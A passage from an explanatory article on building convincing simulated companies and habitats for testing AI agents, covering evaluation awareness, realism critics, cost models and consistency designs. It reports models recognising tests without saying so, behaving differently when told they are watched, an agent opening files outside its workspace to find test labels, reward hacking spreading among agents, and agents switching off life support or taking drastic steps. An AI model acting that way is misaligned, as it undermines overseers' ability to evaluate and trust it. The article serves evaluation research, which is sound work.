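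The task itself can also make an agent suspicious. If the finance agent, an hour into its first day, found an unlocked file proving that the chief executive was stealing from the pension fund, that would look like a test even if the company's records agreed perfectly. Better consistency can reduce environment-driven suspicion, but not task-driven suspicion.

Souly and colleagues measured the environment's share by keeping the task the same. They collected logs of UK AI Security Institute staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model summarise each task. Then they ran those tasks in their simulated environment and asked several models to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. Most models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time.

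The same environment was less convincing when the task was to do AI safety research that the model had a chance to sabotage. Every model Souly and colleagues asked found those sessions more test-like than the real ones. The tasks themselves made the sessions look like tests, so a more consistent simulator would have made little difference. Souly and colleagues add that this suspicion is less of a problem if real users also give the model such tasks, because the model would then be just as suspicious in real use.

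### Two ways to measure suspicion

The simplest measure is how often an agent brings up being tested without being asked. A second language model searches the agent's messages and written reasoning for such remarks, and people check what it flags. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and 17.1% when it reasoned first. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%.

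How often an agent is counted as suspicious depends on how the tester treats rewinding. If the simulator rewinds each time the agent voices suspicion, the final version of the conversation may contain no suspicious remark even though three earlier versions did. Souly and colleagues therefore report separate figures for the final version, any version and the average over all versions.

The other usual measure gives a model two transcripts, one simulated and one real, and asks which is which. Ahlqvist and colleagues report the realism win rate, which is the share of pairs in which the model picks the simulated transcript as the more realistic. A rate of 50% would mean that the model can't tell the two apart. They treat unprompted remarks as a lower bound on awareness, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it. The comparison is closer to an upper bound, because the question prompts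 the model to look for clues.

Testers can also show a model a single session and then ask whether it was an evaluation. A newer model may identify more evaluations this way than its predecessor did, yet mention being evaluated less often unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes the UK institute's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. Spontaneous mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, but the share of evaluations that the model identified when asked rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. A tester who counted only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the simulation had become more convincing.

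Reading the model's internal activity might settle the matter, but the available methods aren't good enough yet. Donnelly and colleagues trained a language model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and never to discuss tests in its reasoning. They used the symbol to check three families of methods that look for awareness in a model's internal activity, and none could reliably predict when it would appear. The trained model reacted mostly to exam-style questions. In one condition it added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers in a multiple-choice exam but to only 0.2% in a set of simulated workplace scenarios, so the experiment is little help in judging silent suspicion in a simulated company.

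Training also affects how often a model mentions tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work that tracked these remarks across the training stages of OLMo-3, an open model. They were almost absent after the model had learned to predict text, but became much more common when it learned from example answers. They fell when it learned from people's preferences, then rose again with reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check. A tester comparing how convincing two simulators are should therefore try both on the same model.

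### From almost never to almost always

How often models treat an exchange as an evaluation varies widely with the setting. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) examines how models' written reasoning handles hints about preferences that come from either the user or a tool. Of the 15 models, 11 treated the exchange as an evaluation in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition.

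Cybersecurity tests are at the other extreme. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Most of the models considered, in a majority of runs, whether internet services such as the code-sharing site GitHub were simulated. This was reasonable because real cybersecurity exercises can include imitation services. Still, every model except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated.

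The highest figure comes from a more recent test, done before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2. The UK institute found that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The test was part of the work behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The model may have considered the possibility and then rejected it, and the figure doesn't separate the effect of unlikely tasks from that of unrealistic surroundings. But if a model considers the question in nearly every run, the simulator can't rely on the agent never thinking to check.

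### What gave a lunar habitat away

The most specific evidence about environments comes from a simulated moon base. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) put AI models in charge of the base's life-support systems to see whether an attacker's messages could persuade them to switch the equipment off. Ordinary code calculated the air, water and power, using a version of BioSim, a simulator that grew out of NASA research. In early trials the agents still worked out that the base was simulated, and Habdank corrected the clues they reported.

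| What gave the simulation away | Correction |
|---|---|
| Equipment readings of zero at the start | The base runs for 24 simulated hours before the agent takes over |
| Sensor times that counted up from zero | Calendar dates |
| Placeholder names for the crew | Names of living astronauts |
| Two readings in one shift with the same time | Each use of a tool moves the clock forward slightly |
| BioSim's own reporting style and sensor names | Realistic equipment names |
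| Crew members who briefly vanished, flows on the wrong scale, units that didn't match the controls | Repairs to the simulator |

One agent also opened program files outside its workspace, found the attack labelled as test material, and refused it.

Only the stopped clock and the faults in the last row are contradictions. The placeholder names were the same every time an agent looked, so a record of commitments would have preserved them. An agent could still tell that a world was simulated if an on-demand simulator with perfect memory called the warehouse supervisor "Employee 3".

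Consistency did help at least once, in a later episode where an agent cited the plant's physical consistency as a reason not to believe the attacker.

After the corrections, words such as "simulation" appeared in only three of the agents' reports across 672 episodes, and never before the attack began. They were more common in the reasoning that some models wrote before their reports. Grok 4.7 used such words there before the attack in 54 of 72 episodes (75%), compared with 8% for the older Grok 4.6 and between 3% and 34% for three versions of GPT-6. The count is rough, since an agent may also use the word "simulation" when thinking about how to model the plant.

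In 52 of Grok 4.7's 54 episodes, the first mention came in the first shift, when the agent was still surveying the base, so it is very unlikely to have come from contradictions that build up over several days. The job may have been the clue, since nobody has yet put a language model in charge of a moon base. Habdank made the corrections while developing the simulation and didn't test them one at a time, so the results don't show how much each clue mattered.

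### Letting the tested model criticise the simulation

Habdank found the clues by reading reports and fixed them by hand. Ahlqvist and colleagues automated a similar process. Their starting point was Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which a language model writes the user's messages and the tools' replies. Before each message or reply reaches the tested agent, it goes through these steps:

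1. The simulator writes a candidate.
2. A separate copy of the tested model reads the agent's transcript so far, plus the candidate, and explains what would make it look more like real use.
3. The simulator revises the candidate.
4. Another copy compares the old and new versions and picks the one that looks more real.

The main version of the method puts each of four candidates through two rounds of criticism, then enters the four results in a knockout contest. This takes 31 language model calls, seven for each candidate and three for the contest, compared with one for the ordinary simulator. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested it on 149 scenarios and measured the realism win rate against real chatbot conversations.

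| Model tested | Ordinary simulator | With criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Even with these gains, Opus 4.8 picked out the simulated transcript 93% of the time. Part of its success comes from the tasks, since few ordinary conversations resemble a test for dangerous behaviour. To remove this difference, Ahlqvist and colleagues started some audits with the first messages from 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each audit with the original session. They tried the criticism method and also ran the tested model inside the real Claude Code software, with the simulator supplying only the content. With either method alone, the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20%. Souly and colleagues had come much closer to 50% with older models. The two experiments used different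 sessions and simulators, but newer models may also be better at spotting a simulated environment.

Unprompted remarks were much easier to suppress. In a variant with 11 rounds of criticism, the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 19% to under 1%, but the model could still identify the simulated transcript in 89% of pairs.

Ahlqvist and colleagues checked whether the money would have been better spent on longer tests by giving the ordinary simulator 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several versions of each conversation. This still cost only 59% to 81% as much as the audits with criticism. The most realistic version of each conversation reached a win rate of 18% on Sonnet 4.6, against 28% with criticism on the same 50 scenarios. But the longer tests were better at drawing out bad behaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest using criticism only on crucial turns, or stopping once a reply is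 realistic enough, though they tried neither.

Making the audits more realistic also made them stray from what they were meant to test. Language models scored how closely each audit followed its instructions, from 0 to 1, and with GPT-5.5 the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The drop came from GPT-5.5's advice as a critic, since only about 9% of its criticisms took the test's purpose into account, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The score fell modestly for the other models, and realism improved even in audits that still followed their instructions closely.

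The method makes replies more plausible in general, but the results don't show how many of the improvements removed a contradiction. Its critic also reads only what one agent has seen. In the company, a bank statement for the finance agent could look natural to the critic and still contradict the warehouse agent's count. Catching that would require a critic that reads all three transcripts together.

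### Starting from something real

A simulator has less to invent if the session begins with real material. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a simulator continue each for up to three exchanges. On a sample of the results, a judge model picked the continued sessions over other real ones 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for simulated sessions written from scratch.

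In 900 continuations, no model asserted that it was being tested, and only five continuations contained an ambiguous remark. One of the 100 untouched sessions contained a similar remark, so a little suspicion is normal in real work. In one continuation, Kimi K3 said an identifier looked like a "fake mocked value". Software normally computes this kind of identifier, a long string, from stored data, but the simulator had made this one up. It did not contradict anything the model had seen.

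These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the judge read the real part of each session along with the continuation, and three exchanges give the simulator few chances to contradict itself. A tester could start the company from a real firm's records in the same way, but every real invoice would then be a commitment, so the simulator would have to stay consistent with more facts from the start.

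### Does suspicion change what agents do?

Researchers can test directly whether suspecting a test changes a model's behavior by inserting or deleting a remark such as "this is probably a test" in its reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which such edits changed how often a model acted covertly. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff made similar edits to reasoning models that anyone can download and found small effects at most. Aranguri and Bloom found that models that mention being tested tend to behave more safely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that their study also showed that suspicion made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark.

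Anthropic suppressed signals inside Mythos Preview that are linked to awareness of tests and monitoring. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the company's report, the model then cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it, but its tendency to deceive or seek power hardly changed. Even with the signals suppressed, it misbehaved less than two older Claude models in which Anthropic had not suppressed them.

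Telling models that someone may be watching can change their answers a lot. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* on an experiment in which Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas where following a rule meant setting aside a value such as sympathy. Depending on the model, they followed the rule 5 to 50 percentage points more often when told that their answers might be monitored than when told that they wouldn't be. An agent that only finds an odd delivery date has much weaker evidence that anyone is watching.

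Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found no sign that looking like a test changed a test's result. Kaplan trained two small models on harmful advice and measured how far their answers to a set of questions shifted. If the models had been hiding the change from testers, their answers should have shifted least on the questions that looked most like a test. Those answers shifted as much as the others, although Kaplan doesn't rule out some influence.

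Most of this work is about whether suspicion makes a model look safer than it is. But a model that decides its surroundings are simulated may instead behave worse, because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in a simulated version of an incident in which Mythos 5 had caused trouble. Both took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, and whenever they took one, they had first stated that their environment was simulated. Because they were right about that, Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

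On Habdank's moon base, suspecting a simulation made no visible difference to what the agents did. The outcome depended on their trust in the channel that carried the attacker's messages. All six Grok 4.7 agents switched off life support when the messages came through a channel they had been told to trust, and none did when the same messages came from a supposed peer. In each case, five of the six had already referred to a simulation.

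The evidence supports an effect on results for some models on some tests, and the direction depends on what the model believes. A finance agent that thinks an auditor is watching may refuse to pay a doubtful invoice, while one that thinks the money isn't real may pay it without checking. A tester who sees only the payment can't tell which belief produced it, so no standard adjustment will correct the score.

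One partial check is to drop the runs in which the agent voiced suspicion and see whether the result still holds. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* applied this check to the difference it measured between hints from users and hints from tools. The difference remained, and for Kimi K2.6 it grew from 0.215 to 0.241. The check can't remove runs in which a model was suspicious but didn't write it down.

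A simulator can also change a test's result without changing how suspicious the models are. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made their audits more realistic, bad behaviour became more common in three models and less common in GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's bad behaviour had consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found blatant wrongdoing and could reach nobody in charge. The realistic audits no longer contained that situation. Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests but went along with harm buried in routine work. Part of the change therefore came from giving the models different situations, and a tester could easily mistake this for the effect of a more convincing world.

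### When agents compare notes

All these experiments measure suspicion one agent at a time. None lets the purchasing, warehouse and finance agents compare their records, so they don't show how often a group would notice what its members miss on their own.

A simple calculation suggests that pooling could matter a great deal. Each mismatch that an agent finds should change its odds that the company is simulated according to

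new odds = old odds × (how common such mismatches are in simulations ÷ how common they are in real companies).

Real companies also lose chairs and misprint bills, so a mismatch may be only modestly more likely in a simulation than in a real company. Suppose it is 4 times as likely, and each agent starts with a 10% suspicion that its world is simulated, which is odds of 1 to 9. An agent that finds one mismatch moves to odds of 4 to 9, or about 31%. If three agents each find one and share them, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 9, or about 88%. This assumes that the mismatches are unrelated. Three mismatches caused by the same lost delivery would be much weaker evidence.

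A mismatch like the one in the chair order is harder for the tester to foresee, because no one suspects anything until the agents exchange figures.

However, agents may not share their suspicions. On the moon base, models that called the setting a simulation in their reasoning almost never said so in their reports. The warehouse agent might report only that the delivery is ten chairs short, leaving each colleague to draw its own conclusion.

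*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) presents causal evidence that cheating can spread between AI agents as well as emerge on its own. Vaid gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test and told them not to write code just to pass it. Only 7% of agents working alone broke this rule. Vaid also ran teams of 4 and 16 agents that shared a file listing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it was accepted. This isn't evidence that suspicion spreads in the same way. An agent that copies an accepted cheat gets its own code accepted too, whereas believing a colleague's hunch that the company is fake brings no such reward, and the agent can check the hunch against its own records.

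Vaid's results also show how easily a tester could misread an experiment on suspicion. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference between teams and agents working alone to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence and an empty record of teammates' work, 30 of 68 cheated. To find out whether talking makes agents more suspicious, a tester could give three agents the mismatched chair records, let them exchange messages in half of the runs, and repeat the runs with records that agree. The instructions would have to be identical except for the permission to send messages.

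## When does partial consistency cost less than building the whole world?

A tester who wants three agents to compare their records must first decide how much of the company to build. A simple model of the work involved helps with that decision. Its numbers are illustrative, and one unit is the work of creating one fact, such as a supplier's address or the weight of a load.

The full company has 100,000 facts and costs 100,000 units. The model assumes that the builders derive all the facts from one set of rules, which makes them consistent by construction, so nobody has to check them against each other. With on-demand generation, the simulator creates only the n facts that agents ask for, but it checks each new fact against every earlier one, at 0.001 units per check. The total is

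n + 0.001 × n(n − 1) ÷ 2.

| Facts requested | Creating them | Checking them | Total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 13,200 | 13,200 | 87,100 | 100,300 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 220,000 |

For a short test that uses 2,000 facts, generating them on demand costs 1/25 as much as building the whole company, but for a long test that uses 20,000, it costs more than twice as much. The two approaches cost the same at about 13,200 facts, or 13% of the company's facts.

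### Checking less

An index reduces checking by filing each fact under the people, products, orders and dates it concerns, so the simulator compares a new fact only with entries under the same headings. If there are at most 50 such entries for any new fact, each one takes at most 1.05 units. The 20,000 facts then take at most 21,000 units instead of 220,000, and on-demand generation takes fewer units than building the whole world until agents have asked for about 95,000 facts.

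The risk is that the index fails to return the relevant entry. For example, the simulator might file the carrier's bill for the brackets under the carrier and the date, but file the weight of one bracket under the supplier's catalogue, and so never compare the two.

Comparing every pair of facts wouldn't reveal that error either, because it takes three facts to show that the bill is impossible. If the simulator also checked every group of three, and each check took as much computation as checking a pair, the break-even point would fall to about 840 facts. Ordinary code that multiplies the bracket's weight by the number of brackets takes far less computation, but someone has to write that rule.

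### What the simple model leaves out

The model assumes that a fact takes the same amount of work to produce in either kind of world, which overstates the work of building a whole world with code. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates a company with 20,000 employees and about 250,000 records in roughly nine minutes. Most of the work is in writing the rules. If writing the rules for the illustrative company took 5,000 units of work and running them took another 100, the break-even point would be about 2,350 facts.

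A tester can also build a full company once and reuse it. Building it takes 100,000 units, as many as 25 tests that each invent a new company at 4,000 units per test.

But a company has to change from day to day. A second generator by Gruenbaum and colleagues makes databases for a given list of business questions. By default, it adds 5% new rows to each table every day, changes another 5% and deletes 2%. At that rate, the full company needs 12,000 changes on its first day. If each change took one unit of work, the changes would take more work within eight days than building the original company. An on-demand simulator has to update only what agents have seen or could infer.

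### Reported costs

Language models have made small executable environments very cheap to build. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 1,000 of them, such as shopping and travel services, each with its own database. They cost 57 cents each and averaged 35 tools, about 2,000 lines of code and 129 records. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports spending $302.12 on 1,118 environments for agents that operate apps through their screens, or 27 cents each, and nothing more to run them. For comparison, *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites a project in which people spent more than 1,800 hours designing about 360 computer tasks, or roughly five hours each.

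*EnvScaler* (2026) reports costs of about $1 per environment and 6 cents for each scenario within it. Testing accounted for three-quarters of the environment cost, so checking can be the largest expense in executable worlds too.

A language model acting as the simulator has to run again for nearly every reply. Suppose, again for illustration, that each reply costs one cent. An executable environment, at 57 cents, would then cost as much as 57 replies. Tasks in *Agent World Model* take 8.5 steps on average, so the code would pay for itself by the seventh run. Developers who use reinforcement learning pass that point at once. Wang, Xu and colleagues, for example, start 1,024 copies of their environments at every training step. A tester who needs one unusual company for one afternoon may never do seven runs.

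Smaller models can make replies cheaper. *EnvSimBench* replaced several large models in EnvScaler's production process with one specialised model. It reports that costs fell by over 90% and that 204 environments passed the quality test, up from 191, but acknowledges that the test resembled the model's training data. Figures for whole simulated cities are incomplete. *Memphis* gives the cost of running Claude Opus 5.5 as the manager, $2.88 to $12.46 a trial, but not the cost of the model that simulated Cairo.

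The cheap environments are also small and unrelated to one another. A hundred of them cost $57, but a customer of the simulated shop has no account with the simulated airline. A tester who wanted to combine them into a simulated company would first have to generate the shared customers, orders and payments.

How much harm a contradiction does depends on what the world is for. In training, an agent may learn useful habits from an inconsistent world. Wang, Yin and colleagues found that agents trained on web and phone screens generated by a language model did better than agents trained the same way on real screens. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that environments run by code were more useful for training than ones simulated by a language model. On one test of tool use, their mid-sized model scored 53.8 before training, 52.5 after training with GPT-5 as the simulator and 65.9 after training in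 the code-run environments. For a larger model, the difference between the two kinds of training was only 2.5 points. A single contradiction can matter much more in a test that depends on agents not realising they are being tested.

### The chance of exposure

Suppose agents make k cross-checks, each comparing what two of them know about the same thing, and each check has a probability p of revealing a contradiction. The chance of at least one contradiction is

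1 − (1 − p)^k.

Ten agents form 45 pairs. If each pair makes 20 cross-checks, k is 900, and with p at 0.1%, the chance that at least one check fails is about 59%. Three agents at the same rate make only 60 cross-checks, which lowers the chance to about 6%. To keep it below 5% for ten agents, p would have to be below about 1 in 17,500.

These figures cover only pairs. Ten agents also form 120 groups of three, and if each group makes another 20 checks at the same risk, the chance rises to 96%.

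The formula assumes the checks are independent, which they usually aren't. One wrong delivery date can cause every check that involves the delivery to fail. If the 900 checks came in groups of ten that always passed or failed together, there would be only 90 independent chances of failure, and the risk would fall to about 9%. But a failure would then give the agents ten contradictions at once, which are harder to explain as a clerical error.

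An agent that notices a contradiction may not conclude that it is being tested. If agents drew that conclusion from one contradiction in five, the chance that at least one of ten agents would do so would be about 16%.

A tester could discard every exposed run and start again. With a 59% chance of exposure, getting a clean run takes about 2.5 attempts on average, which raises the cost of the 2,000-fact test from 4,000 units to about 9,800, still a tenth of the cost of the full company. However, agents that compare records carefully expose the simulation more often, so the surviving runs would come disproportionately from careless agents. The tester also has to recognise an exposed run, which is hard if the agents keep their suspicions to themselves.

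### How errors affect a score

Some errors do no harm because no agent ever meets them. *Memphis* states this as a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result about learning from simulated environments:

|J_P(π) − J_P̂(π)| ≤ R_max × Σ E[ε(h_t, a_t)],

where the sum runs over the steps t = 0, 1, …, H − 1.

- P is the real environment and P̂ is the simulated one.
- π is the agent's policy, meaning how it chooses actions from what it has seen.
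- J_P(π) and J_P̂(π) are the agent's average scores in the two environments.
- R_max is the highest possible score, and the lowest is zero.
- H is the number of steps. At step t, h_t is the history of everything that has happened so far and a_t is the action the agent takes.
- ε(h_t, a_t) is the simulator's error at that step, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two environments give to any possible outcome.
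- E is the average over the situations this agent would reach in the real environment.

The proof runs both environments side by side, and the agent takes the same actions in each as long as the histories match. At each step, the histories separate with probability equal to the error, so the chance that they ever separate is at most the sum of these probabilities. If they do separate, the scores can differ by at most R_max.

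Suppose the finance agent's score is between 0 and 1. The simulator has an error of 0.5 for the customs office, but the agent deals with customs in only 2% of runs, and only once in each. That error adds 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 to the bound. An error of only 0.002 in every bank statement adds 0.002 × 100 = 0.2 if the agent reads 100 statements per run, so the tester should fix the bank first.

The inequality limits the difference in scores, which can be small even if agents often detect the simulation. An agent can notice an impossible freight bill, conclude that the company is fake and still pay the right invoices. A tester could apply the same proof to detection by replacing the score with 1 if the agent decides its world is simulated and 0 otherwise. This would limit how much more often the agent reaches that conclusion in the simulator than in a real company. But h_t would have to contain what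 all the agents see, since an error may be visible only when they combine their views. The tester would also need estimates of the errors.

Such estimates require many observations. With just five promised times, *Memphis* could place the real technicians' rate of lateness only between 27% and 85%. It calculates that narrowing this to within ten percentage points would take about 65 cases, or 13 projects like this one. More observations wouldn't correct a simulator that ignores its facts file, although an audit could catch that. Somebody would have to visit the shops the workers never went to and collect the missing information.

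### Three designs

A tester can keep one authoritative state, let the simulator keep a record of commitments, or give separate generators a shared seed.

| Design | Cost | What it covers | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative state | Mostly before the test, then little for each answer | What its builders included | A missing feature or a bug in the code |
| Record of commitments | Generation and checking for every new answer | Anything an agent asks about | Two plausible answers that can't both be true |
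| Shared seed | A method for each kind of fact, then little for each answer | Facts with exact rules, until an agent changes them | Answers that agree but break a total, or a change that one generator hasn't received |

Li and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between the reliability of code and the range of what a model can generate. Code is only relatively reliable, though. When two language models examined 100 of the environments by Wang, Xu and colleagues, one found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. The bugs blocked 14.0% of tasks by one count and 11.5% by the other. Still, a bug in code tends to recur in the same way, so the builders can reproduce and fix it.

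Code can also make a world repetitive. Era by Eon once generated a large company whose recorded calls contained 74,167 lines of dialogue built from 42 sentences. After Gruenbaum and colleagues rewrote the text generator, there were 19,794 different lines, but the most common one still appeared 631 times. An agent that searched the call archive would find the repetition, even though no two records conflict.

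A record's weakness is that it preserves mistakes. *OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026) compared two ways of writing a company's documents about ten technical incidents. In one, ordinary code set the facts and a language model wrote only the text. In the other, language models worked from earlier documents. The code-controlled documents scored 0.46 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for matching the true facts. Working from earlier documents made the others agree with one another, but later documents repeated whatever earlier ones had made up. Such an invention would become true in a company with no prior facts, but it does damage when it conflicts with something the tester has fixed.

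Separating facts from text leaves a smaller gap. In OrgForge, the model reviews a colleague's code in prose and records its verdict in a separate field, and the program acts only on the field. If the prose praises the code but the field asks for changes, the program sends the code back. The state is safe, but an agent that reads the review and checks the result will see the mismatch.

Era by Eon combines a seed with a complete state, since each of its simulated products can rebuild the whole company from the same seed. The seed saves communication but not the work of creating the company. To save that work too, a tester needs constructions like the shuffled staff list, which can compute a single fact without building the rest.

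### What to fix in advance

A tester can mix the designs. It makes sense to fix a fact before the test if agents can reach it by several routes, if many other facts follow from it, or if the result of the test depends on it. The forged invoice meets the last condition. In the simulated company, the division might look like this:

| Kind of fact | Fix before the test | Leave until an agent asks |
|---|---|---|
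| Totals | Bank balance, stock of each product, number of people on leave | Which pens are in the stationery cupboard |
| Identities | One entry for each employee, supplier, product and order | An employee's hobbies |
| Timelines | Dates of orders, deliveries and payments | Small talk at a meeting |
| Causal links | Which delivery led to which bill and stock increase | How the supplier words an apology |
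| Real-world facts | Postcodes, distances, public holidays | The colour of the supplier's carpet |

The simulator can invent the facts in the right-hand column late because little else depends on them.

Era by Eon also generates its data in order, starting with the staff, then the customers, and then the deals, support tickets and calls. A ticket can therefore come only from a contact at an existing customer, and a deal can belong only to someone in the sales team. Some employees have already left the company, but the records they created remain under their names.

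OrgForge gives each employee a separate clock. When several employees take part in the same exchange, the program sets all their clocks to the latest time among them before moving time forward, so no reply can carry an earlier time than the message it answers.

Causal links also determine which documents should be absent. In OrgForge, a simulated customer writes only when something in the company gives them a reason, such as the failure of a system they rely on. Customers who don't use that system stay silent. The same approach would fix the carrier's missing bills, because recording a delivery would create the bill even if no agent had asked for it.

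In the cost model, suppose the tester fixes 3,000 facts and the agents then ask for 1,500 others. If the simulator checks each new fact against all the earlier ones, including the fixed ones, the total is about 10,100 units. That is two and a half times the total for inventing 2,000 facts on demand, but a tenth of the total for building the full company. The extra work goes into the facts that agents are most likely to compare.

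### Sending in probe agents

A tester can look for contradictions before the real test by using probe agents with the same roles and permissions as the agents under test:

1. Each probe looks up as much as it can and keeps a transcript.
2. Another agent reads all the transcripts together and lists every fact that more than one probe has evidence about, including facts that follow only from several records combined.
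3. It looks for contradictions in that list, while ordinary code recalculates the totals and checks the order of events.
4. The tester corrects the rule behind each contradiction and repeats the process in a newly generated company.

The last step needs a new company because developers who repeatedly correct a generator can fit it to the examples they keep looking at. Gruenbaum and colleagues therefore score every change on a seed they never used in development. The lowest score for any company on that seed was 91 out of 100, compared with 94.9 among the 23 companies in their main comparison.

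They also test for missing patterns, which probes could overlook. For their question-based databases, they copy a table and shuffle each column separately, which keeps every value but breaks its connection to the rest of its row. A program then tries to tell the original rows from the shuffled ones. If it can't, the original has no visible relationships between columns either. For example, large customers may place orders no bigger than those of small customers.

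If 3,000 independent cross-checks reveal no contradiction, a tester can be about 95% confident that p is below 0.1%, which still allows a 59% chance of exposure with ten agents. Showing that p is below 1 in 17,500 would take about 53,000 clean checks. These figures assume that the probes detect every contradiction they meet, so the tester should plant some contradictions to measure the detection rate. If the probes find only 16 of 20, the tester needs 3,750 clean checks instead of 3,000 to reach the same bound.

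Probing also reveals less about a world generated on demand. If the company comes from a fixed state or seed, the agents under test will meet the same starting facts as the probes did. An on-demand simulator that restarts with an empty record will invent different facts, so the probes measure how often it makes mistakes but don't check the company the agents will see. The tester could keep the probes' record, but the simulator would then start the real test with many more facts to stay consistent with.
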